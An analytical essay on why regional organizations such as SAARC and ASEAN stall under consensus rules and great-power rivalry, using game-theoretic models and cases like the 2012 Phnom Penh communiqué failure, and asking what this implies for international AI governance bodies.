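# Why regional organizations stall under rivalry, and what that predicts for international AI bodies

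## Regional organizations, rivalry and what it means to stall

A regional organization is a standing body that the states of one region set up by treaty or declaration, with regular meetings and usually a secretariat. Examples include the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Alcázar, Jetschke and colleagues (2025), in *(Don’t) Fear The Regional Organization*, studied 75 such bodies across seven decades and found that, as a group, they have taken on more subjects and more decision-making power. Yet some have stopped deciding anything important, while others with similar rules have kept working.

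The summit records of South Asia's and Southeast Asia's regional organizations show the difference between a stalled organization and an active one. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC), whose eight members include India and Pakistan, last held a summit in Kathmandu on 26 and 27 November 2014, according to The Pioneer's *Maldives ready to help revive SAARC* (2026). ASEAN's leaders generally meet twice a year. They closed their 49th summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

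Yet the two bodies have similar formal rules: SAARC decides by unanimity and ASEAN by consensus, so one member can stop a decision in either. The voting rule alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The Kathmandu Post's *Members push to revive SAARC, but India holds firm* (2026) attributes SAARC's paralysis to the unanimity rule combined with the rivalry between India and Pakistan. A blocking rule may do little harm until two important members have lasting reasons to use it, and the harm may also depend on whether the other members can go ahead without them.

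### The parts of a regional organization

Most regional organizations share five parts. The charter, or founding treaty, sets out the organization's purposes, its organs and how it makes decisions. The summit brings together the heads of state or government and is normally the highest authority. A council of ministers, often the foreign ministers, meets more frequently and handles policy. The secretariat, a permanent staff under a secretary-general, prepares meetings and follows up on decisions. The budget pays for the secretariat and sometimes for joint projects.

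The details vary a good deal, as SAARC's *Charter of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation* (1985) and ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) show.

| | SAARC charter | ASEAN charter |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | Once a year, or more often if members think it necessary | Twice a year |
| Ministers | A council of foreign ministers, twice a year | A council of foreign ministers and three councils for security, economic and social affairs, each at least twice a year |
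| Secretariat | One sentence establishing it | A secretary-general with a five-year term, four deputies, and staff who may not take instructions from any government |
| Money | Voluntary contributions | Equal yearly contributions to the secretariat's budget |
| Decisions | Unanimity at all levels | Consultation and consensus; failing that, the summit may decide how to decide |
| Partial participation | Committees for projects of more than two but not all members | Flexible participation in carrying out economic commitments, if there is a consensus to allow it |
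| Disputes between members | Excluded from discussion | Mediation, arbitration and, as a last resort, the summit |

ASEAN's charter is the more elaborate of the two, but an elaborate charter is weak evidence of a strong organization. For example, equal contributions keep the secretariat from depending on one rich member, but they also tend to limit its budget to what the poorest member will pay.

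### How a proposal becomes a decision

A proposal usually starts with officials and moves up to ministers. In SAARC, a technical committee works out a project and its cost. The standing committee of foreign secretaries (the top civil servants in the foreign ministries) then approves the project and its financing. New areas of cooperation and questions of policy go to the foreign ministers, and the heads of government sit above them. Since the unanimity rule covers every level, an objection can end a proposal at any step, including the early ones, where no minister has to defend the refusal in public.

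Ministers responsible for particular fields do much of this work in ASEAN. ASEAN (2007) lists these ministerial bodies in an annex to the charter; the January 2026 reprint of the annex has 44 entries, ranging from defense to sport. Each body reports to one of the three councils in the table. The foreign ministers prepare the summit, and the leaders decide. The secretary-general then monitors how members carry out the decisions and reports on this every year.

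The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement shows what remains to be done after a treaty is negotiated. Ministers signed the agreement, which aims to make the regional digital economy more open and interoperable, on 14 November 2026. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date of entry into force. Under most treaties, members have no obligations to each other until the treaty enters into force, and little changes after that unless each government adjusts its own laws and administration.

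The European Union, by contrast, can bind all its members to a law, including those that voted against it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts legislation. The Council of Ministers, where the governments sit, then passes it, in many fields by majority vote and jointly with the European Parliament. The Commission checks whether members comply, and the EU's Court of Justice can impose sanctions if they do not. Alcázar and colleagues note that the move from unanimity to majority voting removed each member's veto, and that the member states added checks on the stronger institutions in exchange.

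### Decision rules and kinds of member

Under *consensus*, a decision passes if no member objects. The chair presents a draft, asks for objections and declares it adopted if there are none. Under *unanimity*, every member must agree. For example, *Bhutan proposes Topgay as next SAARC secretary general* (Giri, 2026) reports that all seven other SAARC members had to concur when Bhutan nominated Sonam Topgay as secretary-general in August 2026. A member that dislikes a proposal but does not want a quarrel can let it through more easily under consensus, because it only has to stay silent. In practice, though, any member can block a decision under either rule.

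A *qualified majority* is a fixed share of the votes, higher than one half. If a body of eight members requires six votes, it takes three objectors to block a decision that the others support.

The value of a veto depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the members reach no decision. If ministers fail to agree on a lower tariff, the old tariff stays, and the member that preferred it gets its way by doing nothing. If they fail to renew an observer mission, the mission ends when its mandate expires, which benefits any member that wanted the observers gone. The same voting rule can therefore preserve an existing arrangement or end it.

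Members also differ in power. A *hegemon* is a member much stronger than the rest, able to fund cooperation or withhold the resources it needs. India, by far the largest economy in South Asia, is the hegemon in SAARC. A *rival pair* is two members that each treat the other as a security threat and judge a deal partly by what the other gains. India and Pakistan are the standard example. A rival pair may reject a road that would make both countries richer if one expects the other to move troops along it. A state can be a hegemon toward most of its neighbors and a rival to one of them, as India is.

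*Flexible participation* is any arrangement that lets some members adopt or carry out a commitment while others stay out. Under ASEAN's version, called "ASEAN Minus X", nine of the eleven members might open a market now and the other two when they are ready. The ASEAN charter allows this only for implementing economic commitments, and only by consensus, so a single member can still stop the others from going ahead.

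### Signs that an organization has stalled

A stalled organization still exists and may hold meetings, but it makes no progress on its stated purposes. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) calls such organizations "zombies" and puts nearly 38 percent of the economic organizations it studies in this category. To count as alive in the study, an organization must meet at least once a year and make some progress toward its mandate.

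Missed summits are the easiest sign to see, because the charter usually states how often leaders should meet. SAARC's leaders should meet every year but have not met for twelve years. The rank of the officials who still attend lower-level meetings is a finer measure. According to Giri, SAARC held no meeting above the level of its programming committee, where officials of joint-secretary rank sit, between 2020 and August 2026. Gray describes the same decline in other failing organizations, where governments send fewer and less important delegates.

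Unfilled posts can also be a sign of stalling, but a less reliable one. The Caribbean Community, a trade organization with its secretariat in Guyana, had trouble attracting applicants for senior positions but could still fill junior ones, according to a 2012 report that Gray cites. SAARC can fill the post of secretary-general even when activity above that level has halted completely. The nomination rotates among the members in alphabetical order, so India and Pakistan give up very little by agreeing to it. Review Nepal's *Vice President Yadav Calls for Revitalizing SAARC in Talks with New Secretary-General* (2026) shows that Topgay had taken office by early December 2026, when Nepal's vice president raised the organization's revival with the new secretary-general.

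A regional organization may collapse if its members stop paying their dues, because its secretariat can no longer hire staff or host meetings that senior delegates think are worth attending. A budget can also lapse without any member refusing to pay. If the members cannot agree on a new budget and no rule carries the old one over, the organization loses its authority to spend.

Agreements that governments sign and never carry out are harder to detect, because the signing ceremony looks like success. Gray looked for them in the trade figures of seventy economic organizations. The standard gravity model predicts how much two countries will trade based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. Gray classed an organization as a zombie in any year when it still met but its members traded less than the model predicted.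 This test is easy to pass, because the model predicts trade without any agreement. It is also indirect, since a civil war can depress trade however well a secretariat does its job, and trade figures don't measure an organization's work on other problems, such as disease control.

Declarations can also hide a stall when they contain no obligations. A declaration with real obligations commits specific members to actions that the others could later verify. The number of documents is a poor guide, because a count gives a treaty such as the digital agreement the same weight as a joint statement, and the chair has an incentive to make the count high. *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes* (Sarabia, 2026), for example, reports the Philippine president's own favorable account of the country's year in the chair.

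None of these signs alone proves that an organization has stalled. A summit may be canceled because of an election or an epidemic, and an organization that meets often may still produce nothing. The case is strong when several signs persist for years and concern the subjects that the members put at the center of the charter.

### Stalling, dying and modesty by design

Organizations seldom dissolve. Gray finds that a dead organization more often continues to exist formally but never meets and shows no visible activity. The difference between a dead organization and a stalled one can be small, and organizations move from each state to the other. The Arab Maghreb Union, which joins five North African states, held meetings until 1994. An attempt to revive it with a summit in 2001 failed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and in 2012 the group met in full for the first time in eighteen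 years. A stall therefore need not be permanent, though one meeting after eighteen years is only a slight recovery.

Other bodies do little because their members never wanted them to do more. Some cooperation problems need little formal organization, because once states have agreed on a common standard, each has its own reasons to keep to it. Governments may also set up an organization to remain inactive until they need it. Gray's example is the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, founded in 1982. It has been relatively inactive since the invasion of Grenada in 1983, apart from occasional military exercises, but it hasn't stalled, because its purpose was to be ready.

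The fair standard is thus the one the members set for themselves. SAARC's founders kept contentious and bilateral issues off the agenda, so its failure to settle the dispute over Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, is not evidence that it has stalled. But the members also promised to meet every year and to "accelerate economic growth" in the region, and they have clearly broken the first promise.

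An unproductive organization may still be useful if it keeps officials from hostile states in contact. Gray accepts this possibility, provided that regular meetings and summits continue. SAARC does not satisfy that condition at the level of ministers and leaders, though *India blames Pakistan for SAARC stagnation amid Maldives push* (Raj, 2026) reports intermittent technical exchanges.

An organization can also fail in one field and succeed in another. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, achieved little in trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in the first Liberian civil war, and it has since built a peacekeeping infrastructure that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as Africa's most effective. It is therefore often more accurate to describe an organization as stalled on a particular subject than as stalled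 altogether.

### Why the question matters for AI

The United States and China, whose participation matters most to any international arrangement on artificial intelligence, are strategic rivals. A body that admitted both would contain rivals from the start, and one that left either out would have no authority over AI development in that country. Their rivalry already affects the meetings of other organizations. In Manila in November 2026, shortly before President Trump was due to meet ASEAN's leaders, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, urged China and ASEAN to stay united and ward off interference, according to Interaksyon's *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (2026). Both governments came to ASEAN as outside partners with no vote in its decisions, but each would hold a veto in an AI body that worked by consensus.

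## How a consensus rule lets one objection stop a decision

A government in a consensus body can support a proposal, stand aside without endorsing it, or veto it. Only a veto stops a proposal, so one can pass even when no member besides its sponsor actively wants it. Consensus bodies depend heavily on reluctant members standing aside. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) used game theory to work out when a member has reason to do so.

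### When a reluctant member stands aside

In the model, a member that dislikes a proposal compares what it would gain at once by blocking it with what the block would cost it later. These are the symbols, with *i* standing for any one member:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| hᵢ | How much the member favors the proposal (negative if it is opposed) |
| Δᵢ | The cost of taking a public position, for or against |
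| cᵢ | The additional cost of casting a veto |
| bᵢ | What the member gains from having a decision pass |
| Gᵢ | The immediate gain from a veto compared with standing aside: −hᵢ − Δᵢ − cᵢ − bᵢ |
| Lᵢ | How much worse the member's future is after a veto than after the proposal passes |
| δ | How much the member values a payoff in the next round compared with one today |
| χ | The probability that there will be a next round |
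| β | The weight on the future, δ × χ |

A member supports the proposal openly if hᵢ is greater than Δᵢ. Otherwise it stands aside when

Gᵢ ≤ βLᵢ

and vetoes when Gᵢ is larger than βLᵢ.

Suppose Δᵢ is 0.5, cᵢ is 0.25 and bᵢ is 0.5. A member with hᵢ = −1 opposes the proposal, but its Gᵢ is −0.25, so blocking would leave it worse off even today and it stands aside. A member with hᵢ = −2 has a Gᵢ of 0.75 and would like to block. If Lᵢ is 1 and both δ and χ are 0.9, the discounted future loss is 0.81, which is more than 0.75, so this member also stands aside. If χ then falls to 0.5 because the member doubts the organization has much of a future, the loss shrinks to 0.45 and the member vetoes, even though its opinion of the proposal has not changed.

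The minutes of a consensus decision would look the same whether the members who didn't object mildly approved of it, were indifferent or strongly disliked it. A long list of such decisions is therefore weak evidence that the members agree.

### The most reluctant member sets the limit

A sponsor that expects a veto can ask for less. Let x be the size of the demand, from 0 (an empty text) to 1 (everything the sponsor might want), and let gᵢ be the loss a member suffers for each unit of demand. The largest demand the member will let pass is

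x̄ᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ + βLᵢ) / gᵢ

where cᵢ now covers the whole cost of a veto. The largest demand that can pass in the body as a whole, x*, is

x* = min(1, the smallest x̄ᵢ).

If nine of ten members would accept a demand of up to 0.8 and the tenth would accept only 0.1, the strongest demand that can pass under consensus, x*, is 0.1. Under a two-thirds rule, seven votes are enough, so a demand of 0.8 passes with nine. If nine members had a limit of 0.1 and one had a limit of 0.8, x* under consensus would still be 0.1, because only the lowest limit counts. Under the two-thirds rule, at least four members would need a limit of 0.1 to keep the demand that low.

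The tenth member may value the organization as much as the others do. Suppose bᵢ and cᵢ are each 0.1 and βLᵢ is 0.2 for all ten members. The limit of 0.8 then corresponds to a gᵢ of 0.5, and the limit of 0.1 to a gᵢ of 4. To raise the tenth member's limit to 0.8, the others would have to make its future in the organization fifteen times as valuable. They might find it easier to compensate that member for its loss or to drop the part of the proposal that hurts it most.

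The formula assumes that the sponsor knows every member's limit and can weaken the demand to fit it. In practice, sponsors misjudge these limits, and some demands, such as naming a country, cannot be weakened. The group may then reach no decision instead of a weak one. The comparison with voting also covers only adoption, and the tenth member may ignore the stronger text that the two-thirds rule produces.

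If the existing members' payoffs stay the same, adding members can lower the limit but cannot raise it. The model is also a reason to be careful about blaming a lone objector. Casting a veto has a downside for the member that does it, and one veto is enough to block a decision, so members that share the objection do better to keep quiet and let someone else veto.

A habit of compromise can make vetoes more attractive, because members have less reason to fear the consequences of a veto when the chair can always find softer wording. In another version of the model, two members take turns as sponsor, and a proposal that passes gives the sponsor a gain of x and the other member a loss of x. With a veto cost of 0.5 and a δ of 0.8, the other member will accept demands of up to 0.9 if it believes that a veto would end all substantive cooperation. But that threat is hard to believe when sponsors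 are free to change their proposals. After a veto, a sponsor does better by offering 0.5, which the other member will accept, than by ending cooperation. A member that foresees this can refuse anything above 0.5.

### Why governments choose the rule anyway

Van Elteren and Kleshnina draw on three older explanations for why governments accept a rule under which one member can limit nine others to an eighth of what they want.

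The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that unanimity protects each member from decisions others would impose on it, but makes decisions harder to reach. This protection matters most to a government that expects to be outvoted on its vital interests. A small state with large neighbors may reasonably prefer an organization that does little to one that could order it to open its market or ports.

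Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli started from the fact that most international organizations cannot compel a government to do anything, so their voting rules work only if members choose to comply. An outvoted member will comply only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than what it would save by ignoring the vote. Where it isn't, a majority decision has little effect, and unanimity may be the only rule that members will respect. In the example above, the two-thirds vote requires the tenth member to carry out eight times what it was willing to tolerate. If it refuses, the vote achieves very little when the problem cannot be solved without that member, but a lot when the other nine can get most of the benefit on their own.

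Richard Steinberg offers a less flattering explanation, based on his study of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. He found that members' equal right to object hid the greater bargaining power of the largest. In the model's terms, a large member can raise Lᵢ for a small one by making future trade or aid depend on its cooperation. The small member keeps its veto but can seldom risk using it. Large members may like consensus because it gets them much of what they want with everyone else's formal agreement.

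### ASEAN's charter and the failure at Phnom Penh

ASEAN's charter gives members few ways to overcome an objection. If ministers cannot reach consensus, the matter can go to the summit, but the charter sets no separate voting rule there, so a government that has blocked the ministers can normally block the leaders as well. Serious breaches of the charter also go to the summit, and there is no procedure for suspending or expelling the offending member. Amending the charter requires consensus at the summit and ratification by every member.

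The best-known failure under these rules came in July 2012, when the foreign ministers of ASEAN's ten member states at the time met in Phnom Penh. Thayer (2012), in *ASEAN'S Code of Conduct in the South China Sea*, reconstructed the meeting partly from a leaked record of the ministers' private session. Cambodia held the annually rotating chair. The ministers of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam drafted the usual joint communiqué, and the dispute came down to the wording of one of its 132 paragraphs. The Philippines wanted that paragraph to mention Scarborough Shoal, where Chinese and Philippine ships had been in a standoff. Vietnam was concerned about oil exploration leases that a Chinese state company had awarded inside Vietnam's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls the resources.

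Cambodia refused any mention of the shoal, saying that would mean taking sides. Indonesia and Singapore worked out compromise wording with the Philippines and Vietnam. According to a participant's notes described by USNI News (2012), the Cambodian minister, Hor Namhong, answered that without agreement "there should be no text at all" and left the meeting. The most senior official in Thailand's foreign ministry similarly said that Cambodia had rejected a compromise among the other nine members, according to TODAY's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012). ASEAN's foreign ministers issued no communiqué, though they had issued one after each of their 44 previous annual meetings.

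Hor Namhong blamed the other side. In DW's *Tensions paralyze ASEAN talks*, he denied protecting Beijing, said he had asked for a communiqué without the disputed passage, and argued that a ministers' meeting "is not a court". He had a point, because the Philippines and Vietnam could also have had a communiqué by dropping the passage. Under consensus, each side can accuse the other of blocking. But the accounts from other delegations agree that the drafters softened their wording and Cambodia kept its position, which makes Cambodia the member willing to accept the least.

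The practical loss was smaller than the embarrassment, because a communiqué mostly summarizes a meeting, and at the same gathering the ministers had already adopted the main elements of a proposed code of conduct for the South China Sea. Within days, Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, secured a brief joint statement on the issue. The Asia Foundation considered this useful damage control but judged that ASEAN's credibility had still suffered.

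### How an outside power can work through one member

China has no vote on ASEAN's communiqués, but under consensus an outside power needs only one member's help to block a text, and it can choose the member that is easiest to persuade. It can reward that member for a veto or threaten it with losses if the text passes. Either tactic weakens the strongest demand the group can adopt. In a ten-member group with a two-thirds rule, the outside power would have to win over four members to block a text, probably including some that have their own quarrels with it.

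Some diplomats told Radio Free Asia (*Sea Dispute Rocks ASEAN*) that China had used its influence over Cambodia in 2012 to prevent a damaging statement. Cambodia's earlier conduct fits the account. In April of that year, while the members were still trying to agree on their own draft of the code, Cambodia pushed to include China in the discussions. The Philippines and Vietnam objected strongly, and the members settled on drafting alone, with Cambodia, as chair, acting as the channel between them and China.

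The evidence of pressure is circumstantial. It consists of unnamed diplomats' opinions and a pattern of behavior, and Cambodia denied the charge. A government that depends on a powerful partner may also block a text without being asked, because it can guess what the partner wants. The outcome would be the same, but it might need a different remedy, since exposing secret instructions does not reduce a dependence that is already visible.

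Other ASEAN members may also have quietly shared Cambodia's reluctance. RSIS's *The South China Sea Disputes* (2015) argues that critics of Cambodia overlook the difficulties every ASEAN member has in dealing with a rising China. In the leaked record that Thayer used, the Philippine foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, complained of the "seeming silence" of some other members over Scarborough Shoal. This fits the model's account of lone objectors, since some of the nine governments that accepted the compromise wording may not have minded when it failed.

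### The South China Sea code of conduct

Objections have delayed and weakened the code of conduct for the South China Sea for more than a quarter of a century, though they have not ended the effort. Four ASEAN members (Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam) have territorial disputes with China there. The Philippines asked for a code after China's 1995 occupation of Mischief Reef, which both countries claim. Thayer traces the negotiations that followed. ASEAN agreed on a draft in late 1999 and exchanged drafts with China in March 2000. The two sides disagreed about the area the code should cover, construction on reefs and islets, military activity near the Spratly Islands, and whether a state could detain fishermen in disputed waters. In 2002 they settled for a nonbinding declaration. They needed until 2011, and twenty-one drafts, to agree on guidelines for carrying it out. China accepted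 the guidelines only after ASEAN stopped insisting that its members consult each other before meeting China.

ASEAN's consensus rule cannot account for the whole delay, because China would be a party to the code and would have to consent to it under any ASEAN voting rule. A majority vote among the members could produce a bolder opening position, but China could still refuse to sign.

Some of the weakening did happen inside ASEAN. In January 2012 the Philippines circulated a draft with ten articles. Other members objected, and by July, before any formal talks with China on the text, ASEAN had dropped four of the articles, including those on a joint cooperation area and the permanent committee that would have helped to run it. It had also dropped principles on freedom of navigation and on separating disputed from undisputed waters, and a reference to keeping the region free of militarization.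 The draft kept a mechanism for monitoring compliance and two routes for settling disputes. Some members probably objected because they expected China to refuse, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the consensus rule.

In 2023 ASEAN and China agreed to finish the South China Sea code of conduct by 2026. They held at least ten major rounds of talks in 2026 but have missed the deadline, as three Southeast Asian diplomats confirmed in ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026). On 15 November the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced that the parties had provisionally agreed on about 80 percent of the paragraphs, according to Cepeda's *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (2026). They have settled how the code will relate to the 2002 declaration, but not whether it will be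 legally binding, what area it will cover, or how to define several sensitive terms. Lazaro thought another five or six months might be enough. The work passes to Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, and CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* (2026) also gives 2027 as the year of completion.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates the progress, because the remaining questions determine how much the code will require. The dispute over which area the code will cover was already on the list in March 2000.

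A weak code might have been worse for the Philippines than a missed deadline. Aries Arugay of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research center in Singapore, warned in Cepeda's report that such a code could restrict the Philippines and other claimants but not China. Dindo Manhit, who heads a think tank in Manila, would rather have no code than one that sacrifices the country's maritime rights. Without a code, the Philippines keeps the 2016 arbitration ruling against China's broad claims, although China rejects it. A member in this position can tolerate having no agreement and can use its veto to protect what it already has.

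### Myanmar since the 2021 coup

ASEAN's treatment of Myanmar is a partial exception to the rule that one objection can stop a decision. After the army overthrew the elected government in 2021, ASEAN soon adopted the five-point consensus, a plan that calls for an immediate end to violence and talks among all parties, and offers mediation and humanitarian aid. ASEAN also barred Myanmar's military leadership from political representation at its summits and foreign ministers' meetings. Myanmar wants normal relations restored, but the restrictions remain. The other members have in effect overridden a government whose own conduct was the problem, although ASEAN's charter has no procedure for doing so.

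On 15 November 2026 the leaders kept the restrictions but offered a way to end them, according to CP24's *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026). Thailand and several other members had increased their contacts with Myanmar and wanted the ban eased. According to The New Indian Express' *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar* (2026), Thailand had called for "calibrated engagement", and the leaders' statement used that phrase. The statement also made any return conditional on "sustained and concrete" progress under the five-point plan. This looks like the kind of trimmed proposal the model predicts, since it combines Thailand's wording with its more cautious partners' condition.

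Before the summit, Lin (2026) had argued for that order, with progress before readmission, in *ASEAN must hold the line on Five-Point Consensus for Myanmar's reintegration*. In *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar's return to summit* (Millenas, 2026), Lazaro describes the next step more loosely, saying that Myanmar will work out how to tackle the problem and ASEAN will monitor the results.

The default outcome now favors the members that want to keep the generals out, because restoring Myanmar's seat would take a new decision that any other government could block. Consensus therefore protects the ban from Thai pressure, much as it protected China from an unwelcome paragraph in 2012. But the leaders also encouraged individual members to engage with all sides in Myanmar, in consultation with the chair, so a government that cannot end the ban can still weaken its effect.

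The ban has not brought peace. The United Nations estimates that the civil war has killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million, and Lazaro acknowledged in November that the bombing continues. China, India and Russia have all supported Myanmar's military, which makes it easier for the military to defy ASEAN. The voting rule is hard to blame for this, because although a majority vote could have produced harsher measures sooner, ASEAN has no means of forcing an army to stop fighting.

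### Does consensus keep members in and get decisions carried out?

Defenders of consensus argue that a government that can't be outvoted has little reason to leave, and that a government that has agreed to a decision is more likely to carry it out. VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, similarly credits the "ASEAN method" of consultation, persuasion and gradual progress for the bloc's flexibility and long-term development.

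The record is consistent with the first claim. ASEAN's January 2026 list of members still includes all ten states that signed the charter in 2007, and Timor-Leste has joined them. The ten include the Philippines, which publicly deplored the outcome at Phnom Penh, and Myanmar, whose leaders cannot attend the summits. But consensus may not be the main reason they have stayed. Membership requires little of governments and gives them access to the larger powers that meet ASEAN's leaders every year, so they might well stay under a stricter rule too.

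The evidence supports the second claim less well, because a member can let a decision pass to avoid a quarrel without promising to carry it out. Thayer calls the 2002 declaration on the South China Sea "stillborn", since officials spent more than two years agreeing on terms of reference for the group that would implement it. ASEAN's five-point plan for Myanmar has gone largely unfulfilled for five years. The Antarctic Treaty has the same problem. Its members adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004, environmental liability in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009, all by consensus, and van Elteren and Kleshnina note that none has entered into force.

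Their simulations also show that members can agree often even when their strategies give them an incentive to defect once a dispute begins. Pairs of computer learners played the proposal game for two million rounds, and the researchers checked whether either learner could gain by departing from its strategy at any point, including after a dispute. A pair passed if neither could. In one setting the learners agreed in 95 percent of the final rounds, but only 0.3 percent of the pairs passed. With more optimistic starting values, agreement fell to 77 percent and the share of pairs that passed rose to nearly 40 percent. The parameters do not describe any real institution, so the percentages do not apply directly to ASEAN.

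The argument that consensus improves compliance is also stronger for some decisions than for others. It makes sense to seek a government's consent to a tariff cut or an inspection, because that government has to carry it out. The disputed paragraph at Phnom Penh required no action from Cambodia. The other nine members could have published it without Cambodia's help, and the veto mainly protected Cambodia's relationship with China. Requiring consensus on statements of this kind makes them much less clear and does little to improve compliance.

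ASEAN still makes decisions, and the formula suggests that one reason is that the lowest limit can belong to a different member on each subject. Cambodia had it on the South China Sea in 2012, the Philippines might have it on a weak code of conduct, and the government least willing to readmit the generals would have it on Myanmar's return. A member that blocks one proposal usually wants others to pass, which gives it a reason to use its veto sparingly. A consensus body is in much greater danger of stalling when the same member has a very low limit on almost everything.

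## When the two members that matter most are rivals

Rivalry can lead the same member to accept very little on almost every subject. A government that considers only its own gains will object to some proposals and welcome others. If it also counts its rival's gains as losses, it has a reason to object to anything the rival wants, whether the subject is trade, electricity or floods.

### How much a rival's gain counts

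Suppose two rivals, A and B, are considering a deal that would leave A better off by *a* and B better off by *b*, compared with having no deal. Each government subtracts from its own gain a share, *k*, of what the other would gain. A values the deal at a − kb and accepts it if a ≥ kb. B values it at b − ka and accepts it if b ≥ ka. A's condition means that a/b must be at least k, and B's means that a/b can be at most 1/k. The deal therefore passes only if

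k ≤ a/b ≤ 1/k

| k | Ratios a/b that both accept | Smallest share of the joint gain that each accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Anything above zero |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 33 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 44 percent |
| 1 | Exactly 1 | 50 percent |
| Above 1 | None | More than 50 percent |

When k is above 1, it is larger than 1/k, so no ratio of their gains can satisfy both governments. If k is 1.2, for example, A wants at least 1.2 times B's gain and B wants at least 1.2 times A's. No deal that benefits both can pass, however large the benefits.

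Larger benefits do not help at lower values of k either, because only the ratio of the two gains matters. Take a road worth 70 to A and 30 to B. At a k of 0.5, B values it at 30 − 35 = −5 and refuses, and a road worth twice as much to both would only double B's objection. If A paid B 5, the split would be 65 and 35, and B would consent. At a k of 0.8, A would have to pay more than 14. A government may find such a payment to an enemy hard to defend at home.

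Mistakes about how a deal will split the gains also do more damage as k rises. If a deal would split the gains equally but each side believes the other will get 60 percent, both accept it at a k of 0.5 and both refuse it at 0.8.

The idea that states weigh each other's gains belongs to the realist school of international relations, which starts from the premise that no authority stands above states. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended this idea against scholars who thought international institutions could get self-interested states to cooperate. Those scholars generally assumed that a state cares only about its own gains, so they worried mainly about cheating. Realists also worry that, even if both sides keep a deal, a partner will gain more from it and later turn the difference into military or bargaining power.

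Grieco's own formula is milder than the one above. It values a deal at V − K(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's and K is its sensitivity to the gap. An equal split leaves no gap, so the state accepts it however large K is. The two formulas agree on which deals a state accepts when k = K/(1 + K). A K of 1 gives a k of 0.5 and a K of 4 gives 0.8, but k stays below 1 however large K gets. Complete deadlock therefore requires more hostility than Grieco's formula allows, because a government would have to reject a deal that benefits both sides equally.

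Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that these concerns impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less among many. For example, suppose a state with a k of 0.8 compares itself with the average of nine equally important competitors. A deal with one of them raises that average by only a ninth of the partner's gain, so the weight on that gain falls to about 0.09. Two such states would accept any split in which neither gained more than eleven times as much as the other.

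In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on them. But Snidal had already allowed that relative gains may still matter when a few states are the most central. SAARC fits that exception. It has eight members, but Pakistan measures itself against India, not against members like the Maldives. Because decisions require unanimity, the other six cannot outvote either India or Pakistan.

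### How India and Pakistan came to share an organization

Bangladesh's president, Ziaur Rahman, proposed a South Asian organization in the late 1970s. According to *India and SAARC* (Reza, 2016), India suspected its smaller neighbors of wanting to "gang up" on it. Pakistan suspected that India was behind the proposal and would use it to dominate the region. Both went along, partly because India did not want to be known for stifling the idea and Pakistan feared isolation if it stayed out.

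The foreign secretaries of the seven founding states of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) met in Colombo in April 1981. They agreed to make decisions unanimously and to keep "bilateral and contentious issues" out of the meetings. Desai (2010) writes in *The Political Economy of Regional Cooperation in South Asia* that India and Pakistan joined on the condition that bilateral and security matters were excluded. The first program covered agriculture, rural development, meteorology, health and population, but left out trade and industry.

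SAARC's leaders met less often each decade. IDSA's *South Asian ‘Zombie’*, a commentary from a defense think tank in New Delhi, counts eight summits in the first decade, six in the second and four in the third. Desai found that by 2010 the members had canceled or postponed 10 of 24 possible summits because of poor political conditions. Joint programs advanced when relations between the members were fairly normal and stopped when relations deteriorated.

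When summits did take place, leaders could discuss their disputes privately, without the pressure to bargain that usually accompanies a bilateral visit. The charter did not provide for this. Desai credits a meeting at the 1986 summit with producing the following year's peace accord between India and Sri Lanka, and later summit meetings with helping India and Pakistan reach an agreement on nuclear installations and restart peace talks. The members might have reached some of these agreements anyway, but when a SAARC summit is canceled, the region loses a chance for private talks as well as a discussion of agriculture.

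### The Islamabad summit and its aftermath

Pakistan was due to host the nineteenth summit in Islamabad in November 2016. That September, militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and refused to attend. Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Bhutan also withdrew, and the members postponed the summit indefinitely.

The charter does not clearly give a member the right to block an annual summit. In Dawn's *Killing Saarc* (2018), a Mumbai lawyer points out that the charter says leaders "shall meet once a year" and concludes that no member can veto this meeting. Nepal News' *Forty years on, SAARC struggles to realize its regional vision* (2025) takes the opposite view, that convening a summit requires unanimity like any other decision. The lawyer's reading fits the text better, but this makes little practical difference because nothing in the charter can force a prime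 minister to attend. Majority voting would let the other seven members set a date without India, but that would not solve the problem either, because they represent only about a fifth of the region's economy.

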